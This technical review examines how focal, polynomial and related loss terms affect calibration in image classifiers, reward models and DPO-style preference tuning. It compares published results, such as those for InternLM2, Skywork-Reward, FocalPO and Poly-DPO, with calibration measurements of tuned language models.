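In the two laser-scan tasks, Leng and colleagues added the term $\varepsilon(1-p)^3$ to the existing focal loss, which had $\gamma=2$. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adding a polynomial term raised accuracy from 76.3 to 76.7 per cent, the same gain as label smoothing, and to 77.1 per cent when they also adjusted weight decay. The sign of $\varepsilon$ matters, since $\varepsilon=-1$ lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on ImageNet-21K.

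They measured only the shift in the average probability of the correct class described earlier, not calibration error. Because this average was low, they suspected that the ImageNet-21K network was not confident enough. They may be right, but the average can't establish this, because a perfectly calibrated model can also have a low one. For example, if such a model always gives 0.6 to one class and 0.4 to another, it is right 60 per cent of the time, but the average probability of the correct class is only 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

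The closest substitute for a calibration test of positive $\varepsilon$ is a test of the inverse focal loss, which Wang and colleagues proposed and AdaFocal adopted. With an exponent of 1, this loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by $1+p+p\log p$, while $\varepsilon=1$ multiplies it by $1+p$. Both multipliers rise from 1 to 2 as $p$, the probability of the correct class, goes from 0 to 1, and they never differ by more than 0.37. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the inverse focal loss mostly made the ECE worse before temperature scaling, but after scaling it beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Tao and colleagues retested it on ten pairs and found it unimpressive, since it was the best of seven losses after scaling in only one. It beat cross-entropy in six of the ten, which is about what one would expect if the two losses were equally good.

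A positive $\varepsilon$ would therefore probably leave an overconfident classifier at least as overconfident, though temperature scaling could largely correct this. This is an inference from a similar loss, and a large coefficient, such as the 8 that worked best in Poly-DPO, is even further from what these calibration experiments tested.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A classifier that can decline to answer needs good discrimination as well as a low ECE. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) varied only the amount of label smoothing in networks for ImageNet and for labelling the pixels of street scenes. They let each network reject its least confident predictions and measured the error rate on the rest. Label smoothing slightly reduced errors when the networks answered almost everything. As they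 rejected more predictions, the networks trained with cross-entropy alone made fewer errors than the smoothed ones, and the gap widened with more smoothing. To keep the error rate on accepted ImageNet predictions to 1 per cent, the smoothed networks had to reject nearly every image.

They trace this to the gradient. Let $\eta$ be the true probability that the network's top class is correct, $a$ the amount of smoothing and $K$ the number of classes. Smoothing changes the average target for that class from $\eta$ to $(1-a)\eta+a/K$, so compared with cross-entropy, it pushes the top score down by an extra

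$$a\left(\eta-\frac{1}{K}\right).$$

With $a=0.1$ and 1,000 classes, this reduction is about 0.095 for a prediction that is almost surely right ($\eta=0.95$) and 0.03 for one that is probably wrong ($\eta=0.3$). When two predictions have equal confidence, the one more likely to be right is therefore reduced more. A network that fitted all its targets perfectly would still rank its predictions in the same order, because smoothing lowers the targets in a way that preserves their order. The ranking gets worse because networks fit some inputs much better than others. Dividing the scores by a measure of their overall size before ranking them corrected most of this problem, but did not help networks trained with cross-entropy.

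The main experiments don't include focal loss, but the same subtraction works for it. With two classes and $\gamma=2$, the extra downward push on the top score depends on both $\eta$ and the network's current confidence.

| Extra downward push on the top score | Probably right, $\eta=0.95$ | Coin toss, $\eta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, $a=0.1$, any confidence | 0.045 | 0 |
| Focal, $\gamma=2$, confidence 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
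| Focal, $\gamma=2$, confidence 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Focal loss holds back the better prediction more at a confidence of 0.6, as label smoothing does, but holds back the worse one more at 0.9, with the switch at about 0.83. Focal loss should therefore do less harm than label smoothing among confident predictions, which a cautious system would accept, and it might even help there. Like Xia and colleagues' argument, this compares single training steps and doesn't show where training ends.

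*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng et al., 2022) found that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for detecting a classifier's mistakes. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2024) extended this finding to most confidence estimation methods. These results, along with the squeezed scores that Wang and colleagues observed, make it plausible that focal loss leaves confidence scores somewhat worse at ranking correct predictions above incorrect ones. The size of this effect is unclear, and a low ECE after focal training is not evidence that it is absent.

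### From image labels to preference pairs

The fine-tuned BERT in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments is the closest of these classifiers to a reward model, because it is a pretrained language model. It is much smaller and older than the models people now preference-tune, so its results only hint at how the early findings carry over. Under cross-entropy, BERT's best temperature was 1.4, against 3.8 for the network trained from scratch on the same forum posts. Because BERT had less overconfidence to correct, the focal schedule overcorrected and made it underconfident, with a best temperature of 0.8. Its ECE did not improve, and its test error rose from 16.1 to 17.6 per cent. Label smoothing did better before temperature scaling, with an ECE of 6.0, and worse after it, with 5.7.

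Reward models usually see each preference pair only once, which should also limit the overshoot. The image networks in the original comparison trained for up to 350 epochs, and the benefit of focal loss appeared late in training. Tao and colleagues found that during the first 150 epochs on CIFAR-10, while the learning rate was high, focal loss tended to give worse calibration than cross-entropy.

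If a reward model trained with cross-entropy inflated its reward differences as much as BERT inflated its scores, it would assign 0.77 to a pair with a true preference probability of 0.70. With $\gamma=2$ and the same inflation, it would assign 0.61, so the focal term would turn a 7-point overestimate into a 9-point underestimate. Cancelling the inflation would take a $\gamma$ of about 0.6, but focal loss is numerically unstable at that value unless it is modified.

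The image experiments also don't reproduce the disagreement among annotators found in preference data. Similar CIFAR images nearly always have the same label, so focal loss helps there largely by slowing the model's drift towards certainty. Conflicting labels on similar preference pairs can instead bring a reward model close to the confidence that minimizes the loss, which for focal loss is too low. Training on individual votes from many annotators could test this with images, but these experiments used one fixed label per example.

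The recalibration objection applies fully to reward models, since dividing all rewards by a fitted temperature before reinforcement learning requires only some held-out pairs. It is weaker for DPO, because rescaling the preference probabilities does not change the language model.

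## Experiments that change the loss of a reward model or of DPO

Several teams have added a focal or polynomial term to the loss of a reward model or of DPO. They wanted more accurate rankings or better responses, so they measured ranking accuracy, win rates and automatic quality scores. None of the results below is an ECE or a Brier score for preference probabilities, so one has to infer the effect on calibration from the losses. The terms that did best on the benchmarks often look worse for calibration, since they tend to make preference probabilities more extreme.

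### Focal terms in reward models

The developers of InternLM2, a family of open language models, trained a reward model on up to 2.4 million preference pairs. Many of the pairs were easy, and the developers worried that the model would overfit to them. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) gives the loss they used in place of the plain Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L=-\bigl(1-2\max(0,\,p-\tfrac12)\bigr)^{\gamma}\log p,$$

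with $\gamma=2$. Here $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the observed preference. For a misranked pair the factor is 1, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Once the model ranks the pair correctly, the factor becomes $4(1-p)^2$, which is the usual focal factor times four.

The constant 4 keeps the loss continuous at $p=0.5$, but the slope still jumps there. Just below 0.5, the gradient with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.50, the same as under cross-entropy. Just above 0.5, the magnitude is 1.19, because raising $p$ now also shrinks the factor. It stays larger than under cross-entropy until $p$ reaches about 0.69. Above that, well-ranked pairs get a smaller gradient than under cross-entropy, and at $p=0.9$ the magnitude is 0.012, compared with 0.100 for cross-entropy.

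This makes a prediction of 0.5 unstable when annotators split evenly on a pair. As soon as the model slightly favours one response, the labels for that response contribute a gradient more than twice as large as the labels against it. The expected loss is therefore lowest at 0.61 or 0.39.

| Target probability if the truth is | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
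| Ordinary focal, $\gamma=2$ | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| InternLM2 loss, $\gamma=2$ | 0.61 or 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

So the InternLM2 loss has targets that are overconfident for close calls, underconfident for clear ones, and about right in between. On average they may well be closer to the truth than those of ordinary focal loss, though that depends on how many close calls the data contain. The developers trained for one epoch, so the model may not have come near these targets. They did not compare this loss with the plain one.

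They also added a penalty that matters for calibration, although they had a different purpose in mind. They wanted reward scores to cover a similar range in every training run, so that they wouldn't have to readjust the reinforcement learning that follows. The penalty is

$$-\bigl[\log(r+5)+\log(5-r)\bigr],$$

with a weight of 0.02, and it grows without limit as a score $r$ approaches 5 or −5. Because it pulls every score towards zero, even a pair with a single label gets a finite target. If the penalty applies to both responses in the pair, the target probability is 0.994 with the plain loss and 0.94 with the focal one. The difference is large because focal loss pushes so weakly at high confidence that a very small opposing force can stop it. Weight decay or any other mild regulariser should interact with a focal term in much the same way.

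Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared losses directly in *Skywork-Reward*. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, on about 80,000 preference pairs using different losses. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
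| Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy on single responses | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

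The plain Bradley-Terry loss did best, with the focal loss 0.2 points behind. The whole deficit comes from the Chat category, where the gap of 1.5 points amounts to five or six of the 358 comparisons. The focal loss was slightly ahead on Chat Hard and Reasoning. A small change in the data had a larger effect. When the Skywork-Reward team removed about 5,000 pairs whose prompts might overlap with RewardBench, the average for the plain loss rose from 93.8 to 94.3. The focal term therefore seems to have made no detectable difference to accuracy at the $\gamma$ they used, which they don't report.

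"Focal with penalty" is the InternLM2 loss without the limit on scores. InternLM2's developers describe it as discounting easy pairs, while Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe it as discouraging predictions close to a tie. The slopes above support both descriptions.

Ranking accuracy is a poor measure of calibration, because dividing every reward difference by 2.7 leaves the accuracy unchanged. The tempered log in the table, $(1-p^{k})/k$ with $k$ above 1, is an extreme case, since its expected loss is lowest at complete certainty whenever a majority of annotators prefers one response. Its accuracy was still within a point of that of Bradley-Terry, whose target is the true preference. The hinge loss came within half a point, although no formula can turn its scores back into probabilities. Only the last loss in the table did badly. It trains the model to score each preferred response above zero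 and each rejected one below, but relative labels give no basis for doing so.

Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, trained reward models on about 40,500 human-labelled pairs with a focal Bradley-Terry loss. They studied the models' architecture, in particular how a model condenses the representations of all the tokens in a response into one score. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, their design scored 71.1 on RM-Bench, a test of ranking accuracy, compared with 67.3 for two standard designs. All three designs used the same training loss, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the focal term.

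Miao and colleagues used values of $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.9, far below the 2 or 3 used in the image experiments, and divided the reward difference by a temperature of 1.2 or 1.3 before applying the sigmoid. Fitting with a temperature above 1 makes the rewards larger, while the focal term makes them smaller. Under the limits that Komisarenko and Kull proved, these settings make the target reward differences roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the true ones. This mild underconfidence is plausibly about right for a reward model that overfits slightly, but it would take a calibration test to tell whether it was right for these models.

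### Discounting misranked pairs in DPO

FocalPO uses the inverted focal term, which gives badly misranked pairs less weight. Tong Liu and colleagues derived the loss with the factor $(1-p)^{-\gamma}$ but trained with $p^{\gamma}$. The difference is clear in the gradient with respect to the score at their setting of $\gamma=0.05$.

| Push relative to plain DPO at | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
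| Factor $(1-p)^{-\gamma}$, as derived | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Factor $p^{\gamma}$, as trained | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The first gives extra weight to pairs that the model already ranks with confidence and barely changes the weight of the rest. The second reduces the weight of misranked pairs. All the published results are for the second.

Liu and colleagues tuned Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many language models judged by GPT-4, and Llama-3-Instruct 8B on its own responses, judged by a reward model. They evaluated both on AlpacaEval 2 (805 instructions) and Arena-Hard (500 harder prompts). On each benchmark, a version of GPT-4 Turbo picks the better of the model's response and a reference response. AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled score, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

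| Win rate, per cent | DPO | SimPO | FocalPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.8 |
| Llama, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 48.2 | 53.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama, Arena-Hard | 33.1 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | 18.6 | 21.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 20.6 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| Mistral, Arena-Hard | 16.4 | 17.0 | 17.1 |

(SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses no reference model and adds a fixed margin to the loss.) FocalPO beat DPO in every row, which is some evidence in its favor. However, five of the six gains are 2.3 points or less, and with this many prompts the sampling error of a single win rate is already between 1.4 and 2.1 points. The exception is the length-controlled score for Llama, which rose by 6.5 points. Since the raw win rate rose by much less, FocalPO's answers were probably shorter than DPO's and won about as often.

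It's hard to see how such a small change in the loss could do this, since the multiplier moves only from 0.87 to 0.97 between $p=0.25$ and $p=0.75$. For Llama, Liu and colleagues also searched four learning rates for each method and kept the best result. This treats the methods equally but adds variation, so a difference of a few points between their best results may not come from the loss. Repeating the runs with several random seeds would show whether it does.

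Results on other tasks were mixed. For Llama, FocalPO scored higher than DPO on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions (59.7 compared with 56.3), but lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (72.6 compared with 75.4). For Mistral, FocalPO scored slightly higher on both.

The most direct test of focal loss is a small comparison in the same paper. Liu and colleagues also trained with the ordinary focal term, which did worse than plain DPO, while the inverted term did better. The ordinary term lowers confidence and the inverted term raises it, but the comparison doesn't show that this difference explains the results, because the ordinary term was tested at $\gamma=1$ and the inverted one at 0.05. At $\gamma=1$, the ordinary term's multiplier falls about sixfold, from 1.13 at $p=0.1$ to 0.19 at $p=0.9$, whereas the inverted term's multiplier varies by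 only about a quarter. An ordinary focal term at a similarly low strength might have done no harm.

### Matching the polynomial coefficient to the data

The gains from Poly-DPO are larger. Li and colleagues added the polynomial term $\varepsilon(1-p)$ to Diffusion-DPO, a version of DPO for image generators that start from noise and remove it step by step. Nobody can compute the exact probability that such a generator assigns to a finished image. Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to both images in a pair, has the tuned model and the reference model predict that noise, and compares how much the tuned model's error improves on the reference model's for each image. The preference probability in the loss therefore depends on the amount of noise and the random draw, so a calibration test would first have to average over both.

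They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on three kinds of data and found a different best coefficient for each.

- Pick-a-Pic V2 has nearly a million pairs of images from early generators. Li and colleagues tried ten values of $\varepsilon$ from −1 to 10, and 8 worked best.
- For an over-simple dataset, they kept the preferred images and shuffled the rejected ones among prompts, so that the rejected image usually had nothing to do with the prompt. Negative values worked best here.
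- On their own dataset of a million pairs of newer images, anything between −1 and 1 worked about equally well. They used zero, which is plain DPO, for all their main results on it.

The main evidence for $\varepsilon=8$ comes from GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the objects, numbers and colours that the prompt asked for.

| GenEval score after training on Pick-a-Pic V2 | Untuned | Diffusion-DPO | Poly-DPO |
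|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, overall | 42.3 | 43.0 | 49.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, counting | 37.8 | 38.8 | 51.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, matching attributes to objects | 4.6 | 3.8 | 14.0 |
| SDXL, overall | 55.6 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| SDXL, counting | 43.8 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| SDXL, matching attributes to objects | 15.8 | 18.5 | 31.0 |

The smaller model's gain of 6.9 points is too large to be noise, but its cause is less certain. The Diffusion-DPO scores come from models that other researchers had trained and released, and those models may be weak baselines. Diffusion-KTO, which has no polynomial term, scored 28.1 on HPSv2.1, an automatic measure of human preference. That is close to Poly-DPO's 28.3 and well above Diffusion-DPO's 26.1. But Diffusion-KTO reached only 43.7 on GenEval, so a weak baseline can't fully explain the GenEval results. In Li and colleagues' plots of training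 on these data, Poly-DPO also levelled off at higher scores than Diffusion-DPO.

Their explanation of the gain doesn't fit the gradient. They write that a positive $\varepsilon$ gives more weight to pairs near $p=0.5$ and less to pairs near 0 or 1. But for positive $\varepsilon$ the multiplier $1+\varepsilon p$ is never below 1, so no pair loses weight in absolute terms. The claim is partly right about relative weights. With $\varepsilon=8$, the multiplier is 1.8 at $p=0.1$, 5 at $p=0.5$ and 8.2 at $p=0.9$. Relative to an undecided pair, a badly misranked pair then counts for about a third as much as it does under DPO, as they claim, but a confidently ranked pair counts for 1.6 times as much, not less. They also say the gradient at $p=0.6$ is two to three times that of DPO, but the formula gives 5.8 times.

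The term therefore shifts emphasis from pairs the model ranks incorrectly to pairs it already ranks correctly. FocalPO does the same, but much less strongly. One team describes its method as focusing on correct rankings and the other as focusing on uncertain ones, but that difference doesn't matter for this purpose.

Li and colleagues call Pick-a-Pic V2 conflicted because five automatic measures of image quality agreed on the better image in only 21 per cent of pairs. But the measures would agree just as rarely if they made independent mistakes and each was right 73 per cent of the time. Only disagreement among people, not among measures, changes the true preference probability. The new dataset is also noisy. When 18 people judged a sample of it, the vision-language model used for labelling agreed with their majority on 81 per cent of pairs, so a best $\varepsilon$ near zero doesn't show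 that labels are nearly certain.

In the over-simple dataset, the true preference is close to 1 for almost every pair, so the polynomial term hardly changes the target probability. A negative $\varepsilon$ must therefore have helped by slowing training once the model could tell relevant images from irrelevant ones. This is the only result in the group that agrees with the classifier experiments. Standard training became overconfident, and a term that weakens the gradient at high confidence improved the outcome.

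### Losses that mix the two directions

DRDO, short for direct reward distillation and policy optimisation, uses a focal factor in its original direction. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, wanted a method that copes with pairs on which annotators are divided. Their loss has two parts. The first trains the language model to reproduce the reward differences of a separate reward model, which they call the oracle. The second is

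$$-\alpha\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{1-\pi(y_l)},$$

where $\pi(y_w)$ and $\pi(y_l)$ are the model's probabilities of the preferred and rejected response, and $\alpha$ is a small weight. They argue that the factor keeps training active on ambiguous pairs, where $p$ is about 0.5, and relaxes it on clear ones.

In this loss, $p$ is the sigmoid of $\log\pi(y_w)-\log\pi(y_l)$, without the reference model and $\beta$ used in DPO. For whole responses, that difference is often tens of units in size. If the preferred response is ahead by only 5 units, $p$ is 0.993, and with $\gamma=2$ the factor is below 0.0001. The factor is therefore usually close to 1 when the rejected response is more probable and close to 0 when the preferred one is. A $p$ near 0.5 means that the model finds the two texts about equally probable, which has little to do with whether annotators are divided.

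Raising $p$ lowers this loss in two ways, through the logarithm and through the factor. Nath and colleagues treat the factor's contribution to the gradient as negligible and leave it out of their analysis. But for a preferred response with a log-probability of −100, at $p=0.5$ and $\gamma=2$, that contribution is about a hundred times as large as the part they keep. So near a tie the loss mainly drives the two responses apart, and does so harder the less probable the preferred response is, whereas people usually choose a focal term to treat uncertain pairs gently.

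The results are strong but don't isolate the effect of $(1-p)^{\gamma}$. GPT-4o preferred the DRDO model to a DPO model about 80 per cent of the time on summaries of news articles, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred it 62 per cent of the time on AlpacaEval. Nath and colleagues also tested each part of the loss alone on 40 prompts, and the full method easily beat both versions. Those versions removed either the oracle's rewards or the whole second part of the loss, not $(1-p)^{\gamma}$ alone.

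They also trained on two sets of preference pairs. In the first, annotators were confident and the responses clearly differed; in the second, annotators were unsure and the responses were similar. DRDO's lead over DPO was nearly the same on both, at 79.1 per cent on the first and 79.8 per cent on the second. If the focal factor helped by handling ambiguous preferences, the lead should have been noticeably larger on the second set. It evidently has some other source, most likely the oracle.

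DiscoPOP came from a search rather than from an argument about which pairs matter. In 2024, Chris Lu and colleagues had a language model propose loss functions as code, trained a model with each, and fed its score on a chat benchmark back into the next round of proposals. Writing $z$ for the scaled gap $\beta g$ in favour of the preferred response, one of the best losses they found is

$$L=(1-s)\log(1+e^{-z})+s\,e^{-z},\qquad s=\sigma(z/0.05).$$

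The weight $s$ switches quickly from 0 to 1 around $z=0$, so misranked pairs get the DPO loss and correctly ranked pairs get an exponential loss, whose gradient is $1/p$ times that of DPO. The increase is largest for pairs that the model has only just ranked correctly. With many labels and a true preference of 0.7, the expected loss is lowest at $p=0.76$, so a search that selected only for chat quality also found a loss with an overconfident target. At $z=0$, where every pair starts, the slope has the wrong sign and leads to a shallow local minimum at about $p=0.47$. Training evidently gets past this minimum, presumably because pairs share weights and updates from some pairs move others beyond it.

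### Why benchmarks and calibration disagree

The best-documented gains on preference benchmarks mostly come from terms that raise confidence, whereas terms that lower it did better in the classifier experiments. Some of this conflict arises because the experiments measured different things. A calibration test penalises a preference probability of 0.92 when the true probability is 0.70. A win rate depends only on the responses, so it rises if a wider gap leads to better ones. A term can therefore improve one measure and damage the other. It is harder to explain why wider gaps should produce better responses.

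The simplest candidate is $\beta$. The expansion by Tang and colleagues, described earlier, shows how strongly each loss holds the model to its reference near the start of training. Dividing this strength by its value for plain DPO gives an effective $\beta$.

| Term added to DPO | Effective $\beta$ relative to plain DPO | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary focal, $\gamma=1$ | 1.8 times | worse |
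| Inverted focal, $\gamma=0.05$ | 0.9 times | better |
| Polynomial, $\varepsilon=8$, Pick-a-Pic V2 | 0.2 times | better |
| Polynomial, $\varepsilon=-0.5$, over-simple pairs | 1.3 times | better (for negative $\varepsilon$ in general) |

The first three rows would fit an original $\beta$ that was too high, with every loss that lowered it helping. The fourth fits as well, because a model that quickly becomes overconfident on trivial pairs may need a higher $\beta$. On their own dataset, after supervised fine-tuning, Li and colleagues found that a smaller $\beta$ worked better for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used one. The polynomial term stopped being useful in that same setting. They credit the quality of the data, but a $\beta$ that was already low enough would have had the same effect. Trying several values of $\beta$ with plain DPO on Pick-a-Pic V2 would separate the two explanations. In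 Tang and colleagues' summarisation experiments, tuning $\beta$ removed most of the differences between losses.

The learning rate is a weaker candidate. At $p=0.5$, the polynomial term with $\varepsilon=8$ multiplies the gradient by five, which in plain gradient descent would be the same as a learning rate five times higher. Li and colleagues did see faster convergence, in about 4,500 steps compared with 8,000 for Diffusion-DPO. But Adam-type optimisers, which are standard for this kind of training, rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a uniform increase largely cancels out, leaving the change in relative weights. The learning rate matters more for FocalPO, where the claimed effects are so small that the choice among four learning rates could have an effect of similar size.

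Label noise provides the best argument that higher confidence might be right. If 95 per cent of careful annotators would prefer response A, but 20 per cent of the recorded labels are flipped at random, the recorded preference for A is only 77 per cent. A model trained to match the recorded labels is then underconfident about the real preference. The polynomial term with $\varepsilon=7$ raises the prediction from 0.77 to 0.95, which matches the careful annotators. A focal term with $\gamma=2$ lowers it to about 0.61, further from their preference. On such data a positive $\varepsilon$ could improve calibration against careful annotators while worsening it against the recorded labels.

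A single coefficient can't correct for label noise on all pairs, though. If the real preference is 70 per cent, the same noise lowers it to 62 per cent, and $\varepsilon=7$ raises that to 84 per cent. The correction that works for clear preferences overshoots on close ones, which are common. Nath and colleagues found that the two responses had equal scores in about 17 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs, so these pairs had no clear preference for noise to weaken. If the rate of flipped labels is known, it would be better to build it into the loss directly, since the correction for random flips is a simple formula.

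Label noise could also explain the better responses, independently of the target. Pairs that the model keeps misranking are more likely than others to be mislabelled, so a loss that gives misranked pairs less weight reduces the influence of wrong labels. It also reduces the influence of difficult but correct labels, and none of these experiments shows how many of the pairs given less weight were mislabelled. A straightforward test would be to flip a known share of the labels in a clean dataset and compare the loss terms.

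Judge bias explains some of these results, but not all. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use versions of GPT-4 as judges, and GPT-4 also judged the UltraFeedback pairs on which Liu and colleagues trained Mistral. A model whose loss fits these labels more aggressively may score higher because it learns GPT-4's preferences. The overlap is more direct in one set of DRDO results, with win rates of up to 88 per cent, where the judge was the oracle that DRDO had learned to imitate. Several of the image measures are also reward models, and PickScore comes from the same Pick-a-Pic project as the training pairs. GenEval instead uses an object detector to check whether the requested objects are in the image, so a judge's preferences can't explain the large gain for Stable Diffusion 1.5. That gain remains the best evidence that a confidence-raising term can improve a model's output.

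On current evidence, an untuned $\beta$ seems the most likely main cause of the gains, with label noise contributing on Pick-a-Pic V2. Neither explanation is a reason to expect trustworthy preference probabilities from a model trained with $\varepsilon=8$, and for pairs with many mixed labels, it follows mathematically that the probabilities won't be trustworthy.

Measuring calibration would take little compute. It requires two scores per held-out pair for a reward model, and the log-probabilities of both responses under the tuned and reference models for a DPO model. The Skywork-Reward models and the code for FocalPO are public. A useful test would include pairs that several people have judged, so that the labels can reflect a 70 per cent preference instead of reducing it to a single verdict. It would also report the ECE and Brier score before and after fitting a temperature, and repeat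 the comparison at several values of $\beta$. With only one value, DPO with a focal term could look better calibrated than plain DPO merely because the term had the effect of a higher $\beta$.

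## Measurements of answer confidence before and after preference tuning

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model's calibration fell after post-training, the tuning that follows pretraining. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, credit that report with first observing the problem, which they then found in several open models. Most later measurements show that tuned models give answer probabilities that are too extreme. It is less clear how much of this comes from DPO itself, because few studies change only the preference loss. ECE values below are in per cent.

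### Comparing stages of training

The simplest test compares one model at successive stages of training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) did this with three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, and a version trained with instruction tuning and then DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The proposed explanation is that pretraining and instruction tuning use a proper loss and DPO doesn't. More precisely, the DPO loss is proper for the probability that one answer is preferred to another, but it doesn't determine the absolute probability of either answer.

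*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), in contrast, found that Qwen3 models had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC after post-training than before, at every size and with three ways of measuring confidence. This rules out the claim that post-training always damages calibration, but it isn't evidence that DPO is harmless, because post-training covers several methods.

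Reported calibration also depends on which models are tested. Xiao, Hou and colleagues reported ECEs between 14.2 and 20.1 for four tuned models, chosen partly because they were poorly calibrated. They left out the official Llama-3.1-8B, which was reasonably well calibrated in their tests. Xie and colleagues measured five open models as released and found average ECEs from 11.1 for GLM-4 9B to 25.6 for Gemma-3 4B. GLM-4's ECE was below 4 on three of its four classification tasks.

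### Three kinds of training on the same questions

Xie and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment, training Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three separate runs. Each run lasted 1,600 steps and used the same 35,000 examples from the training sets of their benchmarks. The first used supervised fine-tuning on correct answers. The second used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The third used DPO with the correct answer as the preferred response.

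For the first four tasks in the table, confidence is the probability of the chosen label, rescaled so that the probabilities of the allowed labels add up to one. For the other three, it is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when judging its own answer. Each cell gives accuracy, AUROC and ECE.

| Task | Before | Supervised | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 84.4 / 0.817 / 14.9 | 89.3 / 0.839 / 1.3 | 87.7 / 0.819 / 12.0 | 89.2 / 0.761 / 10.5 |
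| CommonsenseQA | 78.2 / 0.803 / 19.6 | 83.5 / 0.847 / 1.4 | 80.2 / 0.786 / 18.9 | 81.8 / 0.803 / 17.2 |
| AG News (article topics) | 85.6 / 0.750 / 13.2 | 90.4 / 0.842 / 2.2 | 88.8 / 0.700 / 10.8 | 89.5 / 0.751 / 10.1 |
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 79.6 / 0.809 / 18.2 | 91.3 / 0.898 / 4.0 | 85.4 / 0.807 / 13.7 | 89.4 / 0.850 / 10.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.5 / 0.773 / 6.9 | 94.6 / 0.897 / 3.0 | 94.2 / 0.799 / 5.2 | 93.8 / 0.629 / 4.7 |
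| TriviaQA | 54.2 / 0.829 / 25.5 | 52.5 / 0.908 / 5.0 | 54.4 / 0.869 / 19.1 | 53.3 / 0.851 / 17.2 |
| TriviaQA with documents | 72.7 / 0.863 / 15.8 | 72.3 / 0.924 / 6.6 | 73.4 / 0.886 / 15.0 | 72.0 / 0.850 / 12.3 |
| Average | 78.2 / 0.806 / 16.3 | 82.0 / 0.879 / 3.4 | 80.6 / 0.809 / 13.5 | 81.3 / 0.785 / 11.7 |

The supervised run lowered average ECE from 16.3 to 3.4. GRPO and DPO also lowered ECE on all seven tasks, although Xie and colleagues conclude that both methods degraded the reliability of confidence. Average AUROC did fall under DPO, but almost all of the drop came from GSM8K. Without that task, the average was 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after it.

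They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. If a model is nearly certain of every answer, its ECE is roughly its error rate, so getting more questions right lowers it. This explanation fits the classification tasks well but not TriviaQA, where DPO cut the ECE by 8.3 points while accuracy fell by about one point. There, training seems to have moved the threshold at which the model switches from "No" to "Yes".

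The DPO model's confidence still switched abruptly from low to high. When Xie and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA answers into ten equal groups by confidence, the model's confidence was 0.000 in the lowest four groups, where its accuracy was 14 to 27 per cent, and 1.000 in the highest five, where its accuracy was 62 to 90 per cent. It was therefore underconfident in the lowest four groups and overconfident in the highest five. The supervised model's confidence rose gradually across the groups, from 0.12 to 0.94.

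This matters for a system that looks up documents only when its confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25 to 31 per cent with the original Qwen model, but from 1.6 to 83.5 per cent with the supervised model. Calibration mainly gave the operator control over the lookup rate. At similar rates of about 20 per cent, the gain in accuracy was much the same, 7.9 points for the original and 8.3 for the supervised model.

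The DPO run does not represent ordinary preference tuning well. For the classification and self-evaluation tasks, the rejected response was a randomly chosen wrong label. For GSM8K and TriviaQA answers, it was an empty string, so those pairs trained the model to prefer answering to not answering, which it presumably already did. The "before" results also come from a model that had already been trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

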